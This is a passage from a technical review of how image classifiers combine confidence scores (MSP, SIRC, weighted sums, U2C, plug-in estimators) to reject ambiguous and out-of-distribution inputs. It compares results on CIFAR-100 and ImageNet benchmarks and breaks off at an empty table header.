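MSP is lowest at zero and rises towards 1 in both directions. (The example's caption mistakenly calls it "maximal" near the origin.) A threshold on MSP therefore rejects the middle and accepts the tails, however far out they are. A threshold on the density ratio accepts the middle and rejects the tails. The optimal rule rejects both the middle and the tails, and accepts two bands, from about 0.5 to 2.4 on either side of zero. No threshold on either score alone can produce these bands.

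Maximum logit does not solve the problem in general. Narasimhan and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which outliers from an unseen class tend to get a higher MSP and a higher maximum logit than ID inputs. The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not force their overall level to follow P_in(x), let alone the density ratio. That level may still be informative in a real network, as it was for the tissue images.

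### Is the opposite of MSP optimal?

Narasimhan and colleagues make a stronger claim about unseen classes. For pure OOD detection, the optimal rule is to reject when u(x) is above some threshold t. They show that this is equivalent to

reject x when max_y P_in(y | x) ≥ max_y P_te(y | x) / (1 − t)

where both maxima are over the known classes. Since this rejects inputs when the largest probability is *high*, they call it the precise opposite of MSP.

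That description is misleading, because the right-hand side also changes with the input. By the earlier formula, the left-hand side is max_y P_te(y | x) / (1 − u(x)). The same maximum appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves u(x) ≥ t. The inequality therefore doesn't tell us whether outliers have high or low MSPs. Suppose a classifier knows cats and dogs but not foxes, and t is 0.5:

| Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP | Right-hand side | Optimal decision |
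|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | reject |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.70 | accept |
| 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.76 | reject |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | accept |

MSP ranks the inputs correctly if a stream contains only the first two, but in the wrong order if it contains only the last two. The result depends on whether the foxes fall between the cats and the dogs or look like one of them.

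A weaker result does hold: every MSP threshold gives wrong decisions on some distributions. The printed proof swaps "accept" and "reject", but the result can be derived directly. If all nine known classes are equally likely for every input, MSP is always 1/9. With a threshold of 1/9 or lower, MSP accepts every input, and we can choose u(x) close to 1 so that the optimal detector rejects them all. With a higher threshold, MSP rejects every input, and we can choose u(x) close to 0 so that the optimal detector accepts them all.

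Only the failure of accepting outliers carries over to the joint task, since inputs with nine equally likely labels should usually be rejected anyway. We can produce this failure at any threshold below 1 by modifying input 4 so that one known class is as dominant as we like among the nine, and the unseen class is as probable as we like overall. MSP then accepts an input that is almost certainly an outlier.

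### The case for MSP

These examples do not show how common such cases are. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's ability to recognise inputs from unseen classes is highly correlated with its accuracy on the known ones. The relationship held across training losses and network designs, and in a large test on ImageNet. By making the classifier more accurate, they brought a simple baseline to state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. When they improved the leading specialised method's classifier in the same way, the two methods' results differed only marginally. Their baseline used the maximum logit rather than MSP, so the result supports simple scores in general more than it supports MSP.

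Cen and colleagues repeated the test with MSP. Longer training and more varied training images raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 59% to 73%, and the AUROC for OOD detection from 68.6% to 75.6%. By the weighted-average formula above, about two thirds of that AUROC gain comes from having fewer misclassified inputs, which MSP separates poorly from outliers. The rest comes mostly from better separation of outliers from correct predictions, where the AUROC rose from 81.7% to 84.7%. The joint AUROC rose from 81.9% to 84.9%. A better classifier helps with both kinds of failure, but its ability to recognise outliers improves less than the rise in OOD AUROC suggests.

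MSP also compares well with other single scores in several joint tests. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a large pre-trained ImageNet classifier on eight outlier sets, with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers and c_fn = 0.75. MSP had a lower (better) AUC-RC than energy on seven sets and matched or beat maximum logit on six. MSP and maximum logit were within 0.005 of each other on most sets. In a second test, using ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50, energy and maximum logit each beat MSP on eight of twelve sets, usually by 0.01 or less. The largest difference was on pictures of food, where MSP did better, with 0.181 to energy's 0.225.

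Even where these scores perform almost equally well, they can be far from the best possible. In the test with eight sets, MSP's AUC-RC ranged from 0.195 to 0.325, whereas an error-free system would reach 0.115. The gap between scores can also be larger. When Cen and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on a large image collection, MSP had a joint AUROC of 90.5% and maximum logit 92.9%, with almost identical accuracy. Most of the inputs to be rejected in that test were outliers, which favours scores that are good at detecting them.

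When Xia and Bouganis varied the share of outliers and the relative penalty for accepting them, MSP performed best where errors on ID inputs made up most of the risk. As outliers became more common, energy began to outperform MSP on far outliers, such as textures and tissue images, but it still did worse on outlier sets closer to the known classes. Engineers choosing a single score therefore need some idea of how common outliers will be and how closely they will resemble the known classes.

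## Ways of combining two scores

A classifier with one score for ambiguous inputs and another for outliers must combine them into a single decision to accept or reject. If the scores are the conditional error e(x) and the density ratio g(x), each input is a point in a plane, and each way of combining the scores gives a boundary between accepted and rejected points. The optimal rule applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two scores, so its boundary is a straight line.

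| Rule | Accepts x when | Boundary in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | e(x) ≤ s and g(x) ≤ t | two edges of a rectangle |
| Product | (1 − e(x)) / g(x) ≥ t | straight line that pivots on the point e = 1, g = 0 as t changes |
| SIRC | e(x) · (1 + exp((g(x) − m) / σ)) ≤ t | S-shaped curve that never reaches e = 0 |
| Weighted sum | e(x) + w · g(x) ≤ t | straight line that keeps its slope as t changes |

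Here s, t and w are constants, σ is the standard deviation of g(x) over ID inputs, and m is 3σ above the mean of g(x) over the same inputs.

### Two separate thresholds

Two thresholds are easy to set because they depend only on how each score ranks the inputs, so the units of the OOD score don't matter. But no pair of thresholds can reproduce the optimal rule. With the earlier constants, c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, the optimal rule rejects an input when 0.5 · e(x) + 0.3 · g(x) is above 0.2.

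| Input | e(x) | g(x) | Sum | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.215 | reject |
| E | 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 | accept |
| F | 0 | 0.4 | 0.120 | accept |

To reject D, the system needs either a threshold on e(x) below 0.25, which also rejects E, or a threshold on g(x) below 0.3, which also rejects F. Every pair of thresholds therefore gets at least one of the three inputs wrong. Rescaling the scores does not help, because the thresholds would move with them. The same proof works for any positive weights, with D just outside the middle of the line and E and F just inside its ends.

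How much performance is lost by using a separate threshold for each score depends on how many inputs raise moderate doubt about both their class and whether they are in-distribution. In the plane of the two scores, the optimal rule accepts a triangle, while two thresholds accept a rectangle. The largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle covers half its area. If most inputs lie close to one of the axes, two well-chosen thresholds lose little.

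Li and colleagues favour two thresholds and propose two measures for them. DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified, with recall, here the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. DS-AURC is the lowest risk that any pair achieves while accepting a given share of ID inputs, averaged over all shares. A pair can include a threshold that rejects nothing, so neither measure can be worse for two scores than for either alone.

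With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the best OOD score for each group to MSP lowered DS-AURC from 0.202 to 0.196 on near outliers and from 0.368 to 0.313 on far ones. The best addition for far outliers was GRAM, which had the worst AURC of all the methods when used alone (0.549), so a score that performs poorly alone can still complement MSP well. Changing the classifier's training helped more on near outliers. With SURE+, a training method from the same paper, MSP alone reached 0.173 on near outliers and 0.314 on far ones.

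Those figures use the best thresholds for the test data. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as outliers and then tested on handwritten digits. The pair of thresholds had an F1 of 26.0%, against 24.9% for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the test data, the pair would have reached 31.9%. The second threshold therefore raised F1 by about one point, much less than the roughly six points lost by choosing thresholds on the wrong outliers.

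### When a product is optimal

GradNorm, an OOD score, multiplies a softmax-based score by the size of the features. Such a product depends heavily on the scale of its factors. If the factors are 1 − e(x) and 1/g(x), the ambiguous input B from the earlier example (e(x) = 0.45, g(x) = 0.1) scores 5.5 and F scores 2.5. Any threshold that accepts F also accepts B, which the optimal rule rejects.

This problem disappears if the second factor is the probability that the input is ID. With π as the share of ID inputs, the product is then the probability that the label is right:

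P(label is right | x) = (1 − e(x)) / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) · g(x))

If half the inputs are outliers, accepting x when this probability is at least 0.6 means accepting it when e(x) + 0.6 · g(x) ≤ 0.4, which is the optimal rule with the constants above. More generally, this product is optimal under a total budget if accepting an outlier counts the same as accepting a misclassified input.

The same product maximises F1. F1 is twice the number of correct accepted answers, divided by the sum of the number of accepted inputs and the number of ID inputs. Accepting another input therefore raises F1 if the probability that its label is right exceeds half the current F1. If e(x), g(x) and π are known, one number computed from all three does at least as well on Li and colleagues' measure as any pair of thresholds, although they consider it difficult to separate correctly classified ID inputs from everything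 else using a single number.

Ordinary OOD scores are not probabilities, and their zero point is often arbitrary. Xia and Bouganis point out that adding a constant to one score completely changes how the product of the two behaves. In a weighted sum, the constant only shifts the threshold.

### How SIRC works

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to keep the softmax ranking for familiar inputs and give the OOD score more influence as inputs become less familiar. Its formula is

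C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b · (S₂ − a)))

S₁ is a confidence score with maximum S₁max, and S₂ is an OOD score that is low for outliers. The system accepts inputs with a high combined score C. Xia and Bouganis use MSP (maximum 1) or negative entropy (maximum 0) for S₁, and the feature L1 norm or the negative Residual for S₂.

The design rests on four assumptions:

- S₁ is higher for correctly classified ID inputs than for misclassified ones and outliers.
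- S₁ has an upper limit.
- S₂ is lower for outliers than for ID inputs, but does not separate right from wrong predictions.
- S₂ helps to identify outliers even when S₁ is already known.

By default, a is the mean of S₂ on ID data minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. Calculating them requires no outlier data.

With MSP as S₁, the first factor is the estimated conditional error, 1 − MSP. The second factor is 1.05 for an input whose OOD score equals the ID mean, 1.14 at one standard deviation below that mean, 2 at three and 21 at six. Most ID inputs therefore keep almost the same order as under MSP alone.

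The multiplication is also SIRC's weakness, because a very small first factor can offset a large second one. An ID input with an MSP of 0.6 and an average OOD score has a product of 0.4 · 1.05 = 0.42. An outlier with an MSP of 0.99 has a first factor of 0.01, so it needs a second factor of 42 to rank equally. Its OOD score must then be about 6.7 standard deviations below the ID mean.

| MSP of the outlier | Standard deviations below the ID mean needed to rank with the ID input |
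|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.7 |
| 0.999 | 9.0 |
| 0.9999 | 11.3 |

If MSP rounds to exactly 1, C is zero, its highest possible value, so SIRC accepts the input whatever its OOD score. In a weighted sum, the OOD term would have to offset a difference of only 0.39 at an MSP of 0.99, and at most 0.4 at any MSP.

### SIRC on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with three types of image classifier, training each five times on ImageNet-200. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, including those for ViM, an OOD score that combines energy and the Residual linearly. Each entry is the share of unwanted inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified ID inputs.

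| Score | Misclassified ID | Outliers, mean of nine sets | Near-ImageNet-200 | Colonoscopy | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% | 26.5% | 56.8% |
| SIRC (MSP, Residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 27.3% | 11.0% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% | 58.5% | 17.6% | 51.6% |
| SIRC (entropy, Residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% | 58.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% | 14.2% | 29.1% |
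| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 44.6% | 0.3% |

SIRC detected misclassified inputs about as well as the softmax score it started from, with AUROC falling by less than 0.2 points for all three types of classifier. It also accepted fewer outliers on average, but with MSP and the Residual, more than 80% of that gain came from two of the nine outlier sets, noise and textures. SIRC did not improve results on the near outliers.

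Xia and Bouganis varied the share of outliers and the losses. SIRC with entropy and the Residual improved on MSP more consistently than energy or ViM did, and was worse only where ID errors made up most of the risk.

A later comparison by Li and colleagues is less favourable to SIRC. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SIRC using MSP and the L1 norm had a slightly worse AURC than MSP alone on both near outliers (0.245 against 0.241) and far outliers (0.102 against 0.098). On CIFAR-100, it did slightly better than MSP. Weighted sums of the same kinds of score, which Narasimhan and colleagues proposed, did about as well as SIRC on ImageNet and equally well or slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

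### Why SIRC can win with an ordinary OOD score

In the colonoscopy column, the Residual is worse than chance at separating outliers from correctly classified inputs, with an AUROC of 38%. Combining it with entropy through SIRC raises the share of accepted outliers by only half a point, while combining it with energy through ViM raises it by 30 points. The increase is small under SIRC because its second factor cannot fall below 1. When outliers receive OOD scores typical of in-distribution inputs, SIRC ranks them almost as the softmax score would.

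A linear combination can let the OOD score outweigh a large difference in MSP. Suppose one ID input has an MSP of 0.95 and an OOD score one standard deviation below the mean, and another has an MSP of 0.60 and an OOD score one standard deviation above it. If the sum starts from 1 − MSP and one standard deviation changes it by 0.2, the first input gets 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 and the second gets 0.40 − 0.2 = 0.20, so the more confident input is rejected first. SIRC gives them 0.06 and 0.41, so the less confident input is rejected first.

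This does not contradict the optimality of the weighted sum, which requires g(x) itself. The density ratio cannot be negative, so familiarity can remove the doubt about an outlier but cannot compensate for ambiguity. Ordinary OOD scores often behave more like a logarithm of the ratio. If S₂ = −log g(x), the optimal rule accepts x when

MSP ≥ 1 − t + w · exp(−S₂)

and SIRC accepts it when

MSP ≥ 1 − t / (1 + exp(−b · (S₂ − a)))

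Under both the optimal rule and SIRC, the MSP required to accept an input levels off at 1 − t for familiar inputs and rises as S₂ falls. The rules differ mainly for very unfamiliar inputs, where the optimal requirement exceeds 1 and the system rejects every input, while SIRC's requirement only approaches 1. A linear combination of MSP and S₂ departs from the optimal rule for familiar inputs too, because it would accept even a very ambiguous input if S₂ were high enough.

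Franc and colleagues compared the two forms on ImageNet using ordinary OOD scores. The table gives the AuSRT in percent for MSP and for the best combination of each form.

| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 9.54 | 9.80 |
| Weighted sum | 17.40 | 13.37 | 6.76 | 6.95 | 8.66 |

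The weighted sum beats SIRC on three of the five outlier sets. SIRC is better on the two sets of near outliers, where ordinary OOD scores are weakest, but it barely improves on MSP there. On textures, the weighted sum works best when it combines MSP with ASH, a score computed after setting most of the network's features to zero. ASH alone has an AuSRT of 7.03 on that set, so adding MSP makes almost no difference.

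Heng and Soh also add a score based on logits to one based on distances, but they justify the sum differently. They want to estimate the density of correctly classified inputs divided by the density of misclassified inputs, including outliers. If each score is the logarithm of an estimate of this ratio, adding the scores multiplies the estimates. The product equals the true ratio only under further conditions, for instance if the two scores carry independent evidence about whether the label is right and have equal weight. Otherwise, their sum is a heuristic too.

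### A weighted sum with a learned density ratio

Franc and colleagues also tested the optimal rule with a much better estimate of g(x). They trained a logistic regression on the classifier's features to separate ImageNet images from known outliers. For each set of outliers, they used up to half for training and tested on the rest. They note that such a model is impossible to obtain in practice because clean samples of outliers are rare, but it makes a good test of the theory.

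"Default" in the table means SIRC uses its usual settings and the weighted sum uses the weight from the formula for a minimum TPR. "Tuned" means the researchers chose the constants on the test data, which shows roughly what each form could achieve. All values are AuSRT in percent, with equal weight on the two parts of the risk.

| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
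| Weighted sum, default | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.37 |
| SIRC, default | 13.24 | 10.94 | 6.39 | 10.49 | 8.59 |
| Weighted sum, tuned | 5.88 | 6.67 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 5.82 |
| SIRC, tuned | 6.59 | 6.61 | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| g(x) alone | 14.14 | 14.04 | 11.22 | 11.75 | 14.00 |

With default settings, the weighted sum beats SIRC on all five sets, and on SSB-hard its AuSRT is less than half of SIRC's. Tuning narrows the gap on every set, by nine tenths on SSB-hard but by less than half on textures. On SSB-hard, then, SIRC's default settings did more harm than the shape of its boundary, probably because a few very large density ratios inflate the standard deviation, from which SIRC derives both of its constants.

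Tuned SIRC is slightly better on NINCO, at 6.61 against 6.67. The theorem applies to the true e(x) and g(x), but both were estimated here. SIRC also has two constants to tune on the test data, compared with one for the sum.

The choice of OOD score matters more than the choice between the two forms. On SSB-hard, the weighted sum had an AuSRT of 17.40 with the best ordinary score and 6.10 with the learned ratio. Either quantity alone was much worse than the sum. But averages over thresholds can hide exceptions. When the methods were tuned for a TPR of 90% on SSB-hard, g(x) alone had a SCOD risk of 15.1%, close to the sum's 13.9%, compared with 15.5% for SIRC and 45.3% for MSP.

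### Adding a class for outliers

*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) combines the two scores inside the softmax. The paper starts from a simpler rule, reject-or-classify, which uses an OOD score u(x) that is high for likely outliers. The rule rejects an input if u(x) is above a threshold and otherwise returns the classifier's label. The threshold is usually set so that 5% of ID validation inputs exceed it. Because the rule doesn't use the classifier's confidence, it can reject an unusual input that is easy to classify. It also treats every rejection as certain.

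Unified Uncertainty Calibration (U2C) adds an output to the classifier for "none of the known classes". The engineer relabels the 5% of validation inputs with the highest OOD score u(x) with this class, then fits a non-linear function τ that turns u(x) into a logit. The softmax over all L + 1 logits gives the final probabilities. U2C needs no outliers, and τ puts the OOD score in the same units as the other logits.

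Suppose τ(u(x)) is 5 for three inputs:

| Input | Logits for cat and dog | Cat | Dog | None of the known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 7, 3 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| Ambiguous animal | 7, 6.8 | 0.512 | 0.419 | 0.069 |
| Aeroplane | −3, −7 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.9997 |

Reject-or-classify would treat all three alike because they have the same u(x). U2C abstains when τ(u(x)) exceeds the largest logit, so it rejects the aeroplane. But it still classifies the ambiguous animal as a cat, and assigns it a lower outlier probability than it assigns the sharp cat.

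To reject the animal too, an engineer could set a threshold on the largest probability among the known classes. A threshold of 0.6 would accept only the sharp cat. The largest known-class probability is the product discussed above, MSP times the probability that the input belongs to a known class. If both factors were accurate, this score would be optimal for equally weighted mistakes. But U2C learns the probability of an outlier from unusual ID inputs, which always make up 5% of its validation data, so its estimate doesn't reflect how common outliers are in deployment or what they look like.

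Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the two rules on ImageNet. The table gives the error rate of reject-or-classify, followed in brackets by the change under U2C in percentage points. For the three outlier sets, the error rate is the share of outliers accepted.

| Test data | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test images | 25.2% (+0.2) | 34.1% (−0.5) | 27.4% (−0.3) |
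| NINCO | 77.2% (−2.2) | 30.8% (−0.4) | 73.3% (−5.1) |
| SSB-hard | 84.8% (−1.7) | 47.2% (0.0) | 87.1% (−2.0) |
| iNaturalist | 51.8% (−3.5) | 16.5% (−2.2) | 58.5% (−7.4) |

U2C usually helps, but the choice of OOD score matters far more. On NINCO, replacing the maximum logit with the Mahalanobis distance lowers the error rate by 46 points. The Mahalanobis distance has an error rate of only 24.9% on the ImageNet images used to set the threshold but 34.1% on the test images, so part of the improvement probably comes from rejecting more inputs of every kind. The error rate also counts every rejected ID input as a mistake, even if the classifier would have mislabelled it. These results therefore show how well U2C recognises outliers, but not whether it improves the joint task.

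*JUCAL* (2026) uses two constants to jointly calibrate two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble of networks. If all the networks give cat and dog 50% each, the photograph itself is ambiguous. If half are certain of "cat" and half of "dog", the networks lack knowledge about this kind of input. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a softmax score computed from it is the same too. A rejector could use disagreement between the networks as a second score, but this is not a density ratio either.

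## Estimating the rule from in-distribution data alone

An engineer with a trained classifier and its training data can estimate the conditional error e(x) as one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The density ratio g(x) is harder to estimate because the training data contain no samples from P_out, so Narasimhan and colleagues use an existing OOD score in its place. They call this estimator black-box because it accepts any pair of scores, one for e(x) and one for g(x), and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

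### The black-box plug-in estimator

Let s(x) be an OOD score that is high for familiar inputs. The estimator treats s(x) as if it were P_in(x) / P_out(x), the inverse of g(x), and puts both estimates into the optimal rule:

reject x when (1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − MSP(x)) + c_out / s(x) > c_in

With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, a photograph with an MSP of 0.9 and a score of 5 gets 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, so the system accepts it. The rule would be optimal if both estimates were exact.

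Under a rejection budget, only the multiplier λ is left to tune. Raising λ leads to fewer rejections, and rejecting more inputs never makes the SCOD objective worse, so the best λ is the smallest one that stays within the budget. To find it, the engineer needs a sample of deployment inputs but doesn't need to know which ones are outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues train their system on ID data alone, but in their experiments they tune λ on data that include test outliers. They found the estimator robust to errors in the assumed share of ID inputs.

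### Why the scale of the score matters

The rule requires a density ratio, but an OOD score at best ranks inputs. Suppose an engineer doubles every feature in the last hidden layer and halves the weights that turn features into logits. The logits, predictions and MSPs stay the same, but the feature L1 norm doubles, which halves the estimated density ratio 1/s(x) for every input. The rule would then reject different inputs for the two classifiers, even though their logits are identical.

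Tuning λ does not correct this. As the section on the optimal rule explained, the best rejector ranks inputs by how much each rejection lowers the objective per unit of budget. With c_fn = 0.75 and equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, this value is

(0.25 · e(x) + 0.75 · g(x)) / (0.5 + 0.5 · g(x))

The last three columns of the table give the value when the estimated ratio is a tenth of the true ratio, equal to it, and ten times it.

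| Input | e(x) | g(x) | Ratio ÷ 10 | Correct ratio | Ratio × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Fox labelled "dog" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Cat in an unusual pose | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

All three estimates put the inputs in the same order of unfamiliarity. If the budget allows one rejection, the system should reject the fox, but it rejects the blurred animal when the ratios are too small. If the budget allows two, it should reject the fox and the blurred animal, but it rejects the fox and the cat when the ratios are too large. Changing λ only changes how far down the ranking the system rejects inputs.

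SIRC does not have this problem, because it derives its constants from the mean and standard deviation of the OOD score on ID data. Multiplying the score by a constant changes both in proportion, so the decisions stay the same. Narasimhan and colleagues report no such step for the plug-in estimator.

ID data set an upper limit on the scale. The average of g(x) over ID inputs equals the share of outliers that fall where ID inputs can occur, so it cannot exceed 1. An estimated ratio that averages 5 on held-out ID data is therefore too large, but an average of 0.01 may be correct if nearly all outliers fall where ID inputs cannot occur.

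### A bound on the loss from estimation errors

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimator is close to optimal if both of its estimates are accurate. Their bound uses the quantity

γ(x) = P_in(x) / (P_in(x) + P_out(x))

which is the probability that x is ID when ID inputs and outliers are equally common. The estimate of γ(x) is γ̂(x) = s(x) / (1 + s(x)). Let Δ(x) be the total error in the class probabilities, which is the sum over all labels of the absolute difference between the true and estimated probability. The excess risk is the penalised objective of the estimated classifier and rejector minus the lowest possible value. The bound is

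excess risk ≤ 4 · average of (Δ(x) + |γ(x) − γ̂(x)|)

where the average is over an equal mixture of ID inputs and outliers.

To derive it, write w for 1 − c_in − c_out. The objective is twice the average, over the same equal mixture, of one of two penalties:

accepting x: A = w · γ · e + c_out · (1 − γ)

rejecting x: R = c_in · γ

The estimated system can incur extra loss in two ways. One is by returning a label ŷ when another label y* is more probable. The classifier gave ŷ at least as high a probability as y*, so the true probability of y* can exceed that of ŷ by no more than the combined error in the two estimates, which is at most Δ. These mistakes add at most 2 · w · γ · Δ to the loss on average.

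It may also make the wrong choice between accepting and rejecting, which costs |A − R|. The system chooses whichever penalty it estimates to be lower. If this choice is wrong, the true and estimated values of A − R have opposite signs, so |A − R| is no larger than the error in the estimated difference. With ê for the estimated conditional error, that error is at most

w · γ · |e − ê| + |γ − γ̂|

and |e − ê| is at most Δ. Doubling this and adding the loss from wrong labels gives an average of at most 4 · w · γ · Δ + 2 · |γ − γ̂|, which is within the stated bound. The proof printed in the paper's appendix omits the term with |e − ê| and the factor of 2, but the constant 4 in the main text covers both.

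In this derivation Δ(x) is always multiplied by γ(x), so errors in the class probabilities matter only to the extent that an input could be ID. The softmax can give an aeroplane a 98% probability of being a cat without causing any loss if the estimate of γ is close to zero there. Narasimhan and colleagues also show that the average of Δ over ID inputs is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy (the usual training loss minus its lowest possible value). If the excess is 0.02, Δ averages at most 0.2. More labelled ID data can lower this part of the bound, but the part with γ also depends on P_out.

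Because γ lies between 0 and 1, errors in very large ratios have little effect on it. Mistaking a ratio of 16 for 1,600 changes γ by 0.06, whereas mistaking 0.5 for 2 changes it by 0.33. Accurate ratios matter most for inputs that are about as common among outliers as among ID inputs.

The three kinds of picture from the section on the optimal rule show that the bound is loose. Suppose the class probabilities are exact, every estimated density ratio is half its true value, and c_in and c_out are 0.2 and 0.3. The system still accepts the sharp animals and rejects the blurred ones and the sky pictures, so the excess risk is zero. The bound is 0.25, while a system that rejected every input would have an excess risk of only 0.12. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the excess risk disappears as both estimates improve. An engineer can't use it to predict how well a particular score will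 work, because calculating it requires P_out.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the estimator with the feature L1 norm and the Residual, the scores that Xia and Bouganis used in SIRC. The first test used a ResNet-56 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and c_fn = 0.75. The table gives the AUC-RC, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better, and 0.115 is the lowest possible value.

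| Method | SVHN | Places | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.342 |
| SIRC, L1 norm | 0.279 | 0.334 | 0.302 | 0.385 | 0.316 | 0.340 |
| SIRC, Residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.311 | 0.341 |
| Plug-in, L1 norm | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.245 | 0.334 |
| Plug-in, Residual | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.264 | 0.342 |

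When both use the same OOD score, the plug-in beats SIRC in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The gains on SVHN, LSUN and textures are much larger than the variation between training runs. On Places, the 95% interval for the plug-in with the L1 norm runs from 0.293 to 0.343 and includes the average of every baseline trained without outliers, so the gain there could be due to chance.

The size of the gain depends on how much outliers matter in the test. These are the results for SVHN with other settings:

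| Share of outliers | c_fn | MSP | SIRC, Residual | Plug-in, Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.488 | 0.442 | 0.378 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.240 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.336 | 0.269 | 0.187 |

When 1% of inputs are outliers, both combinations perform practically the same as MSP. At 50% outliers, the plug-in's lead over SIRC grows from 0.008 to 0.082 as c_fn rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An organisation that rarely receives outliers, or for which accepting an outlier is no worse than an ordinary error, would gain little from the more elaborate rule.

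The plug-in's advantage over the best single score may be smaller than its advantage over MSP. In a further comparison in the paper, ODIN, a single OOD score, has an AUC-RC of 0.217 on both Places and OpenImages, while the plug-in with the L1 norm has 0.210 and 0.222. The paper describes the same setting for both comparisons, but the same plug-in had an AUC-RC of 0.318 on Places in the earlier one, and the paper does not explain the difference.

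### Results on ImageNet

The results were less consistent with a large pre-trained ImageNet classifier, again with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers.

| Outliers | MSP | SIRC, L1 norm | Plug-in, L1 norm | SIRC, Residual | Plug-in, Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
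| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

With the Residual, the plug-in has the lowest AUC-RC on the first five sets and a higher AUC-RC than both MSP and SIRC on the other three. Its AUC-RC of 0.378 on ImageNet-O is close to the 0.375 that an error-free classifier would get by accepting inputs in random order. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known ImageNet classes in Places, Textures and ImageNet-O. If these three sets are excluded, the plug-in with the Residual beats SIRC on four of the remaining five.

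With the L1 norm, the plug-in is worse than MSP on all eight sets. It treats every difference in the norm as a difference in the density ratio. SIRC uses the same norm but stays within 0.012 of MSP, because it largely keeps the softmax ranking when the OOD score is unremarkable.

The scale probably accounts for part of this loss. Suppose an OOD score had the same distribution on ID inputs and outliers, and so could not distinguish them. A correct conversion would turn every value of the score into a ratio of 1, and the rule would rank inputs exactly as MSP does, so the uninformative score would do no harm. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator often does worse than SIRC when its estimate of the density ratio is inaccurate.

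They repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and the 200 classes of ImageNet-200, using twelve outlier sets. The plug-in with the L1 norm was again worse than MSP on every set. With the Residual, the plug-in beat SIRC on six sets, tied on one and lost on five. None of its gains exceeded 0.010, but its losses reached 0.043 on the near outliers and 0.066 on ImageNet-O.

On ImageNet-O in this test, nearest-neighbour distance alone had an AUC-RC (lower is better) of 0.184, compared with 0.217 for MSP and 0.285 for the plug-in with the Residual. It did worse than MSP on several other sets, including food and iNaturalist, so it isn't a safe replacement for the Residual. Narasimhan and colleagues did not include nearest-neighbour distance in their rule, but they name it as a direction for future work.

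### When one score drowns out the other

Franc and colleagues' experiments with existing scores show what can happen when the scales do not match. Their weighted sum did worse than SIRC on the two near-outlier sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, even with the best OOD score for each set. The table compares the sums with their parts, which suggests a reason. Values are AuSRT in percent on ImageNet, and lower is better. The weight on the OOD score comes from their formula for a minimum TPR.

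| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
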